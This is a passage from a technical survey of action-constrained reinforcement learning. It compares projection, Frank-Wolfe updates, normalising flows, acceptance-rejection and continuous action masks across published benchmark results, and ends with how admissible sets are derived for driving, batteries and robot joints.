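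Frank-Wolfe optimisation's lead over the plain baseline on HalfCheetah shrinks from 3,766 in Lin and colleagues' results to 151 here, a third of a standard error, although the constraint is the same. TD3 with proposed actions and a penalty beats Frank-Wolfe there by 4.7 standard errors and has the higher mean in five of the six tasks with the larger robots. Frank-Wolfe does well on Reacher, but it also scores 0.9 higher than ordinary TD3 there without the extra constraint, so at least some of its strength on that task probably comes from the different form of its update.

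Optimisation layers were too slow for the full comparison on the larger robots, so Kasaura and colleagues repeated three tasks with 16 states per batch. On HalfCheetah, TD3 with an optimisation layer scored 7,053, against 5,826 for the critic on proposed actions and 6,787 for the same critic with a penalty. On Walker it did worse than both, scoring 2,837 against 3,409 and 3,767. The zero-gradient problem therefore did not stop optimisation layers from learning on these robots, unlike in the bike-sharing system described earlier, but the layers took a lot of computation for what they achieved.

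Kasaura and colleagues timed the first 1,000 gradient steps on HalfCheetah with batches of 1, 16 and 100 states. Optimisation layers took much longer than the other methods, and the run time of Frank-Wolfe rose with the batch size because it solves an optimisation problem for every state. Projection outside the learning loop needs a solver only when the agent acts. The radial mappings were faster than optimisation layers, but in SAC they added 140 to 150 per cent to the run time of the simple baseline.

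No mapping was reliable in every task. SAC with radial squashing earned −2.3 in a Reacher task with a tilted elliptical limit, where most other methods earned about 18, and Kasaura and colleagues do not identify the cause. They also report results for the best version of each agent saved during training instead of the last one. This favours methods with unstable training, because an agent's best result counts even if its performance later declines.

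Kasaura and colleagues recommend SAC with a critic that evaluates proposed actions as a starting point, because it ranked among the top three methods in most conditions and is easy to implement. Later methods therefore need to show an advantage over this baseline, not only over OptLayer or plain projection.

### Learned invertible maps

Another approach learns a map whose outputs are nearly all admissible, so the actor's actions rarely need correction. *FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) uses a normalising flow, a neural network that can be inverted exactly. The actor outputs a latent action $z$ with each component between −1 and 1, and the flow turns it into an action $a = f(z,s)$. Training has two stages.

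1. A sampler draws many admissible actions, and the flow learns to turn evenly spread latent actions into actions distributed like the samples.
2. The flow stays fixed while the actor learns, and the critic's gradient passes through it: $\nabla_\phi \mu_\phi \, \nabla_z f \, \nabla_a Q$.

Because the flow is invertible, $\nabla_z f$ has full rank and removes no direction of the gradient. If an output is still inadmissible, a solver projects it onto the admissible set before execution. The buffer stores the executed action, but the actor's update uses the flow's uncorrected output, so the critic sometimes extrapolates slightly.

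Drawing the samples is itself difficult. In the Reacher task, the admissible disc covers only 3.9 per cent of the square of possible torques, so most random draws fall outside it. Brahmanage and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle bouncing around inside the set. For the bike-sharing system, where whole numbers of bikes must add up to 150, they compile the constraints into a decision diagram that can generate valid allocations directly.

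Accuracy and recall measure the quality of the map. Accuracy is the share of latent actions that lead to admissible actions, and recall is the share of admissible actions that the actor can produce. The flow achieved 99.98 per cent accuracy and 98 per cent recall on Reacher, but 97 and 78 per cent on HalfCheetah. The 22 per cent of admissible actions that the actor cannot produce on HalfCheetah may include the best one, and further training of the actor cannot correct this while the flow stays fixed.

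FlowPG achieved higher rewards than NFWPO on Reacher and in the bike-sharing system, and about the same on the other three robots. It also trained two to three times as fast. The other baseline was DDPG with projection, so the experiments did not include the simple method that did best in the 2023 benchmark.

#### Training the flow from constraint violations

Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for samples. Their method, CV-Flows, requires only a function $\mathrm{CV}(a,s)$ that adds up how far an action exceeds each constraint. The flow minimises

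$$\mathbb{E}_{s,z}\big[\, \lambda\,\mathrm{CV}(f(z,s),s) - \log\lvert\det \nabla_z f(z,s)\rvert \,\big].$$

The first term pushes the outputs into the admissible set. The determinant measures how much the flow stretches a small region of latent actions, so the second term spreads the outputs and keeps them from collapsing to one point. With $\lambda = 1000$, the value used in the experiments, the flow is trained towards a density that is uniform inside the set and drops to about a third of that level at a violation of 0.001.

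The agent is a version of SAC that treats the flow and the fallback projection as part of the environment. It stores latent actions in the buffer, and its critic learns the value of a latent action. This saves the cost of passing gradients through the flow. SAC's bonus for randomness then has to refer to the final actions, because an even spread of latent actions can become very uneven after the flow. For a flow with Gaussian latent actions that covers the set evenly, the correction is simple:

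$$\log \pi(a\mid s) \approx \log \mu_\phi(z\mid s) + \tfrac12 \lVert z\rVert^2 + \text{a constant for each state}.$$

Without the term $\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2$, the agent struggled to learn in all tasks.

The comparison used ten runs per method and included the simple baselines with penalties. The returns were similar to theirs. The main difference was in how often the agent needed the fallback projection during training, shown here as a percentage of steps:

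| Task | TD3-type baseline with penalty | SAC baseline with penalty | Frank-Wolfe | FlowPG | CV-Flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, torque disc | 82.5 | 16.5 | 22.7 | 0.03 | 1.7 |
| HalfCheetah, power | 73.6 | 46.7 | 9.7 | 61.1 | 5.0 |
| Walker, power and torque | 84.9 | 20.4 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 1.6 |
| Reacher, non-convex set | 98.2 | 97.0 | 95.5 | 24.8 | 0.01 |
| Hopper, non-convex set | 74.1 | 77.7 | 74.9 | 32.3 | 2.2 |

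These numbers count inadmissible proposals. All five methods sent only admissible actions to the environment, so the practical benefit of proposing fewer inadmissible actions is fewer calls to the solver. On the two non-convex tasks, where projection is slow, CV-Flows ran about ten times as fast as the methods without a flow and at least twice as fast as FlowPG.

FlowPG's 61 per cent on HalfCheetah seems inconsistent with the 97 per cent accuracy reported in the original paper. The two experiments used different settings, but the gap may also have a more general cause. The 97 per cent is an average over evenly spread latent actions, while a trained actor chooses particular ones. If the actions with high values lie near the boundary of the set, the actor concentrates on the region where the flow makes most of its mistakes.

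### Acceptance-rejection

With a stochastic actor, an agent can also keep drawing actions until one is admissible. Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025), in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, build their method ARAM on this idea. It requires only a program that accepts or rejects a given action. If $\rho(s)$ is the probability that a draw is admissible, the accepted actions have the density

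$$\pi^\dagger(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\rho(s)} \quad \text{for } a \in A(s),$$

which is a truncated distribution of the kind Stolz and colleagues study. On average the agent needs $1/\rho(s)$ draws. An untrained actor that spreads its actions evenly over Reacher's square would need about 25, and an actor concentrated in the wrong place could need millions.

ARAM therefore trains the actor to propose admissible actions. It adds imaginary transitions to the data, in which a rejected action leaves the state unchanged and incurs a fixed penalty $K$. Real and imaginary transitions go into separate buffers so that the algorithm can control how much it learns from each. Every stored action is a proposal. When a proposal is accepted, it is also the action executed, so recording the proposed action is the same as recording the executed one.

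Outside the set, a perfect critic would learn the value

$$Q(s,a) = -\lambda_c K + \gamma\, V(s),$$

where $\lambda_c$ is the weight of the penalty and $V(s)$ the value of the unchanged state. This is the same number for every rejected action. The landscape outside the set is as flat as with void actions, since the penalty does not grow with the distance from the set. The actor learns which way to move from the drop at the boundary, which its random samples have to reach.

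Hung and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the imaginary transitions leave the best policy unchanged under any weighting of reward and penalty. With negative rewards, a rejected proposal can score better than an admissible action because it postpones the next loss. If every admissible action earns −10 and the weights are 0.9 for the reward and 0.1 for the penalty, each real step has a weighted reward of −9. A rejected proposal gets only −5 if the penalty $K$ is 50, and $K$ has to exceed 90 to remove the incentive. Shifting the rewards into the range from 0 to 1 avoids this problem.

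The right weighting is hard to choose in advance, so ARAM trains one network for all weightings and uses 0.9 and 0.1 in the tests. On HalfCheetah and Ant, versions with a single fixed weighting did not achieve both a high return and a high share of admissible proposals.

Over five runs per task, ARAM learned quickly and mostly needed between a hundredth and a hundred-thousandth as many quadratic programmes as the other methods. Hung and colleagues also claim that it satisfies constraints better, but their measurements support this only against some methods. Frank-Wolfe had a higher share of admissible proposals than ARAM in four of the eight tasks, a lower share in three and the same share in one. On HalfCheetah, 97 per cent of Frank-Wolfe's proposals were admissible, compared with 78 per cent of ARAM's, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across ARAM's runs.

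ARAM also chose actions fastest. A million decisions on HalfCheetah took 57 seconds, compared with 180 for Frank-Wolfe and 254 for the SAC baseline with a penalty. Even the slowest took about a quarter of a millisecond per decision, which would be acceptable for most robots. The difference in speed matters more in training, or where the constraints are too complicated for a fast solver.

### Convexity, guarantees and local optima

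The methods need different things from the admissible set, and not all of them keep every executed action inside it.

| Method | Shape of set | What keeps the executed action admissible |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | Any | Nothing |
| Projection or optimisation layer | Convex, for a fast and continuous projection | The solver |
| α-projection or radial squashing | A straight line from the centre to any admissible action stays inside | The formula |
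| Frank-Wolfe | Convex | A separate projection |
| Normalising flow | One connected region, for an exact map | A fallback projection |
| Acceptance-rejection | Any set that random draws can hit | Repeated draws, or a projection |

The Frank-Wolfe target is guaranteed to be admissible only if the admissible set is convex. With the motor's two safe ranges, [0, 2] and [3, 5], suppose the projected action is 2 and the gradient points towards larger actions. The farthest admissible action is 5, so with $\alpha = 0.2$ the target is 2.6, which lies in the forbidden band between the ranges. A flow is continuous, so if it maps latent actions to both 1 and 4 newton-metres, it must map some latent action between them to 2.5, which is also forbidden. Training may also leave the flow covering only one of the two ranges, because the CV-Flows loss penalises inadmissible outputs more than missing parts of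 the set.

Acceptance-rejection can handle the gap, but it needs rounding or a tolerance to satisfy exact equalities, because a continuous random draw has zero probability of allocating exactly 150 bikes.

A guarantee for every step also depends on a correct description of the set. Brahmanage and colleagues tested CV-Flows on tasks in which the agent has to estimate the constraint from data, using a linear prediction of how an action changes the distance to a wall. The solver projected the actions correctly but onto an inaccurate set, so the violation rate after projection was still 12 per cent in a simulated spaceship corridor and 11 per cent in an open arena. The SAC baseline had rates of 24 and 14 per cent, and Frank-Wolfe had rates of about 90 per cent in both.

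None of these methods guarantees finding the best admissible action when the critic has several peaks. Frank-Wolfe can stop at the lower of two peaks. An invertible flow does not remove any peaks, since the gradient with respect to the latent action is $(\nabla_z f)^\top \nabla_a Q$, and with an invertible $\nabla_z f$ this is zero exactly where $\nabla_a Q$ is zero. The flow only changes the distances between peaks. If the flow squeezes the forbidden band into a narrow range of latent actions, exploration noise can cross the band more easily, but the actor still has to learn from the actions explored on the other side.

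Acceptance-rejection has the same weakness when the policy is narrow. A Gaussian centred at 1.8 newton-metres with a standard deviation of 0.3 produces a torque above 3 about three times in 100,000 draws. As with exploration noise, such a rare sample improves the critic but does little to move the actor.

Comparing action values can make better use of rare samples. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (Yan, 2026) reweights actions exponentially by reward and cost to form a target distribution, then fits the policy to it. Suppose a policy chooses the lower peak, with value $Q = 0.4$, with probability 0.99 and the higher peak, with $Q = 1.0$, with probability 0.01. Multiplying each probability by $e^{Q/0.1}$ and rescaling raises the higher peak's share to 80 per cent in one step.

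A single Gaussian could not represent this target well, since its mean would lie between the peaks. Yan's policy instead chooses a discrete mode and then a continuous action within it. This would suit the motor, with one mode for each safe range. However, Yan's experiments limit the cost accumulated over a long horizon rather than the actions allowed at each step, so they do not test the method on a known admissible set.

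## Tests of action masking in continuous spaces

Most of the methods described so far for a known admissible set let the actor propose an inadmissible action and then correct it. Action masking instead restricts the policy to admissible actions. Masking is standard when actions are discrete, but continuous actions need a different construction.

### Masks over a list of actions

A policy over a list of actions usually computes a score $l_i$ for each action, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. A mask sets $m_i = 1$ for allowed actions and $m_i = 0$ for the others:

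$$\pi^m(a_i \mid s) = \frac{m_i\, e^{l_i}}{\sum_j m_j\, e^{l_j}}.$$

Suppose a policy gives three torques the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second torque is forbidden. The mask removes that torque and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.71 and 0.29.

Programs usually mask forbidden actions by adding a large negative number to their logits. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this makes their probability virtually zero, not exactly zero. Adding −10 divides an action's odds by about 22,000, so an agent that takes a million steps could still choose it dozens of times. With −100 million, the probability is exactly zero at ordinary computer precision.

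Masking also prevents misleading updates to the logits of forbidden actions. The derivative of $\log \pi^m(a_i \mid s)$ with respect to $l_j$ is $\mathbb{1}[i=j] - \pi^m(a_j \mid s)$. If action $j$ is forbidden, the agent never selects it and its probability is zero, so both terms are zero and its logit receives no gradient. Huang and Ontañón showed in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) that the masked update is a valid policy gradient. In their tests, masking continued to work well as the number of invalid actions grew, while agents trained with penalties sometimes struggled to find even their first reward.

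### Why a density needs more

A continuous policy typically outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, so there are no individual action scores for a mask to remove. Masking can instead set the density to zero outside $A(s)$, but this requires dividing the remaining density by its integral over $A(s)$ so that it integrates to one. When actions have several components, this integral has no closed form for most sets. The agent also needs a way to sample from the resulting density.

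Krasowski and colleagues avoid both problems by rescaling, in what they describe as the first formulation of masking for continuous actions. If a component runs from $a_{\min}$ to $a_{\max}$ and its admissible range is $[\ell, h]$, the mask turns a sample $a$ into

$$\tilde a = \ell + (a - a_{\min})\,\frac{h-\ell}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}.$$

A sample of 0.8 from [−1, 1] becomes 0.4 if the admissible range is [−0.5, 0.5]. Krasowski and colleagues require both ranges to have the same centre, although the formula works without this condition. The condition can exclude many safe actions. If the safe range is [−0.2, 1], the largest range inside it centred on 0 is [−0.2, 0.2], which covers a third of the safe actions.

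Boxes also fit badly when action components depend on each other. In a quadrotor with two independent thrusts, the sum of the thrusts lifts the vehicle and their difference turns it. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (*Excluding the Irrelevant*, 2024) found that the optimisation program computing the admissible set for such a quadrotor often had no solution if the set had to be a box. They therefore developed three masks for more general convex sets.

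### Three masks for convex sets

All three masks work with stochastic policies, which learn from the policy gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\;\mathrm{Adv}(s,a)\,\big].$$

The advantage $\mathrm{Adv}(s,a)$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

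#### The ray mask

The ray mask draws a line from the centre $c$ of the admissible set through the sampled action $a$ and shortens the distance along this line:

$$\tilde a = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{adm}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{full}}(a)}\,(a-c).$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{adm}}$ is the distance from $c$ to the edge of the admissible set in the direction of $a$, and $\lambda_{\text{full}}$ is the distance to the edge of the full action range.

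One example is the diamond $|a_1|+|a_2| \le 1$ inside the box with limits of ±1, with the centre at 0. The line from the centre through the sample (0.8, 0.4) leaves the diamond at (0.67, 0.33) and the box at (1, 0.5). The distance to the diamond's edge is two thirds of the distance to the box's edge, so the mask scales the sample by two thirds and returns (0.53, 0.27).

| Sampled action | Ray mask | Projection |
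|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | (0.27, 0.13) | (0.4, 0.2) |
| (0.8, 0.4) | (0.53, 0.27) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (0.58, 0.32) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| (1.0, 0.6) | (0.63, 0.38) | (0.7, 0.3) |

Unlike projection, the ray mask moves samples that were already admissible, but it always maps different samples to different actions. Projection maps the last three samples to the same action. The ray mask resembles radial squashing, except that it reaches the boundary of the admissible set and has a constant slope along each ray.

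The policy gradient keeps its usual form. The mapping changes the density by a factor that depends on the set and the sample but not on the network's weights, so this factor disappears from the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \tilde\pi_\theta(\tilde a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

An engineer can therefore use an unmodified learning algorithm and treat the mask as part of the environment. However, the mapping is one-to-one only for samples within the full range. A Gaussian also produces samples outside that range, and if the software clips them first, samples clipped to the same point again share an action.

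The mask needs a convex set with a computable centre and boundary. Finding the boundary can require solving a small linear programme for each action.

#### The generator mask

A zonotope is a convex set built from a centre $c$ and several fixed vectors, called generators. It contains every point that can be reached from the centre by adding each generator, scaled by a number between −1 and 1:

$$\{\,c + G\beta \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1\,\},$$

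where the columns of $G$ are the generators. The diamond above is a zonotope with generators (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). With the generator mask, the policy chooses the scaling factors $\beta$ instead of the action. For example, $\beta = (0.6, 0.2)$ gives the action (0.4, 0.2).

If $\beta$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the action is also Gaussian, with mean $c+G\mu$ and covariance $G\Sigma G^\top$. The gradient of its log-density with respect to $\mu$ is

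$$G^\top (G\Sigma G^\top)^{-1}(\tilde a - c - G\mu).$$

If there are as many generators as action components and $G$ is invertible, this reduces to the ordinary gradient. With more generators, several choices of $\beta$ give the same action. The gradient has no component along changes to $\mu$ that leave the action unchanged, which does no harm. The Gaussian formula leaves out the limits on $\beta$, so samples beyond them still have to be clipped to keep the action admissible.

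The mask adds only one matrix-vector multiplication, but it requires a zonotope with the same number of generators in every state. Zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, so they can only approximate a set such as a triangle.

For boxes whose generators follow the axes, the generator mask is equivalent to the rescaling used by Krasowski and colleagues. Stolz and colleagues say the ray mask is too, but when actions have several components, this holds only if the action box and the admissible box have the same centre and proportions. For example, if only the second component is restricted, from ±1 to ±0.5, the ray mask maps (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), while rescaling maps it to (1, 0.5).

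#### The distributional mask

The distributional mask is the direct counterpart of a mask over a list. Its density is the truncated one from acceptance-rejection, where $Z_\theta(s)$ is the probability that an unmasked sample is admissible:

$$\tilde\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{Z_\theta(s)} \;\text{ for } a \in A(s), \qquad Z_\theta(s) = \int_{A(s)} \pi_\theta(a' \mid s)\,da'.$$

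Stolz and colleagues draw each sample with a random walk called hit-and-run. Starting from a point in the set, each iteration picks a random direction and draws a new point from the density along the line in that direction, within the set. They run $N^3$ iterations for $N$ action components, or 8 for two components and 216 for six.

The gradient has an additional term:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \tilde\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta(s).$$

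Stolz and colleagues drop the second term because they cannot compute it efficiently, and they suspect that dropping it slows learning. If the advantages are exact, the omission has no effect on average in the first step on fresh data. The dropped term depends only on the state, and the advantages average to zero over the policy's actions, so the product of the two also averages to zero.

PPO, however, takes several steps on each batch and compares the new density of each action with the old one. Suppose the mean starts on a flat boundary and moves inwards by a tenth of a standard deviation. The probability of an admissible sample rises from 0.50 to 0.54, so ignoring $Z$ overstates the ratio of new to old density by 8 per cent. The PPO agents in the navigation task below used a 10 per cent limit on changes in this ratio, so the error is not negligible.

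The published method assumes a convex set, but the density formula does not require one and could cover the motor's two safe ranges. A narrow Gaussian centred in one range would still rarely sample from the other, as with acceptance-rejection.

### Results with PPO

Stolz and colleagues tested the masks on four simulated tasks, with ten training runs per method and 50 trials to tune the settings. They compared them with ordinary PPO and with an agent whose inadmissible proposals the environment replaced with random admissible actions. In the first three tasks, the admissible actions are those verified as safe:

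- Seeker, a point that has to reach a goal behind a circular obstacle;
- a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has to balance;
- a quadrotor with four action components that has to balance in three dimensions.

The fourth task, Walker2D, limits the total power of a walking robot's six joints by requiring $\lVert a\rVert_2 \le 1$. The episode ends if the PPO baseline takes an inadmissible action.

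| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible share of actions | 70% | 28% | 25% | about 8% |
| PPO without a mask | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

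These are mean returns after training. The quadrotor returns are negative, but the published reward formula gives only positive values, so the experiments probably used a shifted version of it.

In the first three tasks, the masked agents got higher rewards than ordinary PPO from the start of training and converged faster. Three of the ten PPO runs failed to converge on the 2D quadrotor, and none produced a useful policy on the 3D one. But ordinary PPO is not given the admissible set and can choose actions outside it, so random replacement is the fairer comparison. Random replacement did as well as the masks on the 2D quadrotor and nearly as well on the 3D one.

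Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking beats replacement when the admissible set is not too small a part of the action range. This does not hold as a general rule, because the masks had their largest lead on Walker2D, which has the smallest admissible set of the four tasks. One explanation is that replacement there swaps more than nine in ten of a broad policy's actions for random ones, which makes walking nearly impossible to learn.

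Ordinary PPO fails on Walker2D mostly because of the rule that ends the episode. Without the power limit, PPO reached 2,178, slightly more than the ray mask, but only 0.05 per cent of its actions were within the limit. The ray mask therefore produced a walker that stays within the limit and performs nearly as well as one trained without restrictions.

The ray mask's lead over the generator mask on Walker2D is uncertain. If the published standard deviations of 993 and 703 measure the spread across the ten trained agents, the lead is 1.3 standard errors. The generator mask used 36 generators there, so the policy had to choose 36 numbers instead of six. In early trials with 12 generators and a smaller admissible set, the generator mask did better than the ray mask.

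Training on Walker2D took 0.35 hours with ordinary PPO, 0.56 with the generator mask, 0.96 with the ray mask and about 60 with the distributional mask. Stolz and colleagues left out the distributional mask for this reason. In the other tasks, most of the extra time went into computing the admissible set. On Seeker, this raised the training time from under three minutes to 42 minutes with the generator mask and 49 with random replacement.

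### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three treatments on a pendulum and a planar quadrotor, using the same set of safe states for each. They trained TD3, SAC, a deep Q-network, and continuous-action and discrete-action versions of PPO, with ten runs per configuration. None of the protected agents violated the safety constraints, while the unprotected ones still violated them after training had converged.

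Masking did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor, where replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest average reward. The averages combine true masks over lists of actions with the continuous box mask, so they don't show the effect of continuous masking alone. The box also excludes safe actions that the other two treatments can use.

Replacement corrected a smaller share of actions than projection did. The figure for masking is not comparable because it measures the size of the safe set.

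A penalty for proposing unsafe actions made both replacement and projection better than the average unprotected agent. Recording executed actions helped projection but harmed replacement, especially with PPO, which assumes that its data come from its current policy. The clearest failure on the pendulum was continuous PPO using projection with executed actions, which scored −1.14 per step, while most other trained agents scored around −0.07.

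Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection's optimisation problem without a solution, so the agent needed a fallback. Projected actions also often led to states with few safe actions. The next proposal was then more likely to need correction, so a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave the agent with very few options.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend action replacement with a penalty as simple and effective. Masking requires a description of a sufficiently large safe set, whereas replacement with a fallback controller does not. Their survey also mentions an adaptive cruise control study in which masking converged slightly faster than projection.

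### Action aliasing

Action aliasing, in which several proposals lead to the same executed action, may partly explain projection's weakness, but it cannot explain the ranking alone. Random replacement gives every unsafe proposal in a state the same expected value, the average over the safe actions, so the value is flat outside the safe set, whereas projection keeps some slope along the boundary.

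The difference may come from the reward the agent receives after proposing an unsafe action. A random safe action is usually worse than a well-chosen one, so the agent has a reason to propose safe actions itself. Projection often turns an unsafe proposal into an action nearly as good as the best safe one, which removes most of that incentive. Penalties helped in both cases, which fits this explanation.

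Markgraf and colleagues compared projecting actions in the environment, with a critic trained on the proposed actions, to projecting them inside the policy, as in OptLayer. They proved that both versions have the same optimal values. With A2C (advantage actor-critic), whose critic estimates only the value of states, even the individual updates are identical. The choice matters for TD3 because its critic evaluates actions.

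Their experiments covered four tasks, with seven training runs each. Besides a penalty in the reward, they tested two remedies for projection inside the policy. The first adds the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions to the actor's loss. The second trains another critic to predict the discounted sum of all future corrections. These are mean returns for TD3, with the best of four weights for each remedy:

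| Task | In the environment | With penalty | In the policy | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, projection inside the policy did clearly worse than projection in the environment in three of the four tasks. With remedies, it did as well or better, but training took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long. Choosing the best of four weights also makes the remedies look better than they are. The −13.6 for energy management is less reliable than the other results because the A2C results contain exactly the same figures for this remedy, which suggests a copying error.

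The distance loss only brings a proposed action back to the boundary of the safe set. The penalty critic also accounts for corrections that become necessary later, so it can move the action further inside. This helped in the balancing tasks, where good actions tend to lie well inside the safe set. In the navigation task, the best safe action usually lies on the boundary, and the simpler distance loss did better.

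Penalising corrections can worsen control even when it makes them less frequent. In the energy task, a penalty weight of 1 reduced the average number of corrections from 17 to zero, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. In the navigation task, the same weight increased A2C's corrections from 57 to 100 and lowered its return from −19.5 to −50.2.

A mask could avoid aliasing without a penalty. For a deterministic actor with the generator mask, the gradient with respect to $\beta$ would be $G^\top \nabla_a Q$. If the generators span the action space, the mask, like an invertible flow, would remove the zero-gradient problem but not the lower peaks. Stolz and colleagues consider the ray and generator masks applicable to TD3 in principle but tested them only with PPO. They had no projection baseline, and Markgraf and colleagues did not test masks, so neither study measures how much masks gain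 by avoiding aliasing.

### Dangerous and unhelpful actions

Stolz and colleagues call the permitted set "relevant" because a mask can serve purposes other than safety. It may remove actions that are physically impossible, forbidden by a rule or useless, such as attacking in a video game when no opponent is within reach. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) builds its mask from estimates of each action's effects, so that the agent has fewer actions to explore.

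If the boundary of the dangerous actions is uncertain, a safety mask should exclude too much, because a single wrongly permitted action can cause an accident. A mask for unhelpful actions should instead exclude too little, because leaving a useless action available wastes some training time, whereas removing a useful one prevents the agent from using it for as long as the mask is in place.

A mask that blocks unhelpful actions can also be temporary. Huang and Ontañón found that their agents still behaved usefully after the mask was removed. Useful behaviour is not enough to justify removing a safety mask, because the trained policy may rely on the mask to turn its outputs into safe actions.

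### When the mask excludes the best action

Safety masks usually use a convex set that lies inside the true safe set. Such inner approximations are easy to describe and compute, but they can exclude the best safe action.

In Seeker, the program replaces the round obstacle with a straight barrier that touches its near side. If the agent is at (0, 0) and an obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (1.5, 0), the barrier limits the first component of the movement to 0.5. The mask therefore excludes a movement of (0.7, 0.8), although it would clear the obstacle by 0.13.

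The shape of the zonotope causes a further loss, even in open space. The published method fixes the directions of four generators, (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and maximises the product of their lengths as a stand-in for the area. When all actions within ±1 are allowed, this gives an octagon that covers 87.5 per cent of the square and cuts off its corners, so the agent can move diagonally at only three quarters of full speed.

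If the Q-function is smooth, a mask that closely approximates the safe set loses little value. Let $d$ be the distance from the best safe action to the nearest action that the mask allows, and suppose the optimal Q-value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The loss is at most $Ld$ per decision and $Ld/(1-\gamma)$ in total. With $L=1$, $d=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the total could reach 10, but only if the maximum loss occurred at every step. Tests on balancing tasks probably underestimate the loss, because the best actions in these tasks usually lie away from the boundary of the safe set.

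Separate safe regions are harder to handle because a convex set can cover only one of them. Suppose the motor's safe torques are [0, 2] and [3, 4.5]. Maximising the size of the set selects the lower range, even if every good torque lies in the upper one. Stolz and colleagues suggest hybrid methods, which combine discrete and continuous choices as Yan's policy does, but leave them to future work. Such a policy would still have to compare the best values in both ranges.

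## Application studies in driving, energy and robotics

The methods described so far mostly take the admissible set as given. On a real machine, engineers have to derive it from the hardware's limits and a model of how the machine behaves.

### Where the set comes from

Actuator limits are the simplest source of admissibility constraints. *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection* (Chen, Kuo and Ou, 2026) studies a simulated battery whose power may change by at most 20 per cent of its rated 2.5 megawatts from one hour to the next. A battery discharging at 0.75 megawatts may therefore discharge at between 0.25 and 1.25 megawatts in the next hour.

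Reachability analysis computes every state a system could reach under the disturbances the engineer considers possible. Suppose a cart moves towards a wall 1.5 metres away. Its speed is between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second, the controller chooses an acceleration $a$, and bumps in the floor can add or subtract up to 0.2 metres per second squared. After one second the cart has travelled between $0.8 + a/2$ and $1.2 + a/2$ metres, so it cannot have hit the wall if $a \le 0.6$.

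*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) works backwards from the accident, assigning each state the worst constraint violation under the best possible policy. If this value is zero or less, some policy keeps the car safe over the planning horizon. A car at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so its value is −5 metres when an obstacle is 30 metres ahead and +5 metres when it is 20 metres ahead. A similar function of state and action gives the admissible set directly, since a manoeuvre is admissible if its value is at most zero.

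A control barrier function $h$ is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and it limits how fast the system may approach that boundary:

$$\dot h + \lambda h \ge 0.$$

In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) use control barrier functions on two robots. For a joint with speed $\dot q$ and maximum speed $\dot q_{\max}$, they set $h = \dot q_{\max} - \dot q$, which turns the barrier condition into a limit on acceleration, $\ddot q \le \lambda(\dot q_{\max} - \dot q)$. With $\lambda = 10$ and a maximum speed of 2 radians per second, a joint turning at 1.8 radians per second may accelerate by at most 2 radians per second squared, and a joint at its maximum speed may not accelerate further. A small quadratic programme then projects the policy's command onto the admissible accelerations.

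### How one safe step can lead to a trap

A rule that checks only the next step can allow actions that make an accident unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 40 metres away. It can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, and its controller chooses an action once per second. The rule allows any action that does not cause a collision within the next second.

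| Time | Distance left | Speed | An action that the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 20 m/s | Keep the speed, covering 20 m |
| 1 s | 20 m | 20 m/s | Brake fully, covering 16 m |
| 2 s | 4 m | 12 m/s | None, since full braking still covers 8 m |

The collision became unavoidable at the first decision, which left the car with 20 metres when it needed 25 to stop. A sound rule also requires enough room to stop after the step. The car covers $20 + a/2$ metres in the first second and then needs $(20+a)^2/16$ metres to stop. The sum may not exceed 40, so the car must brake at 1.73 metres per second squared or more from the start.

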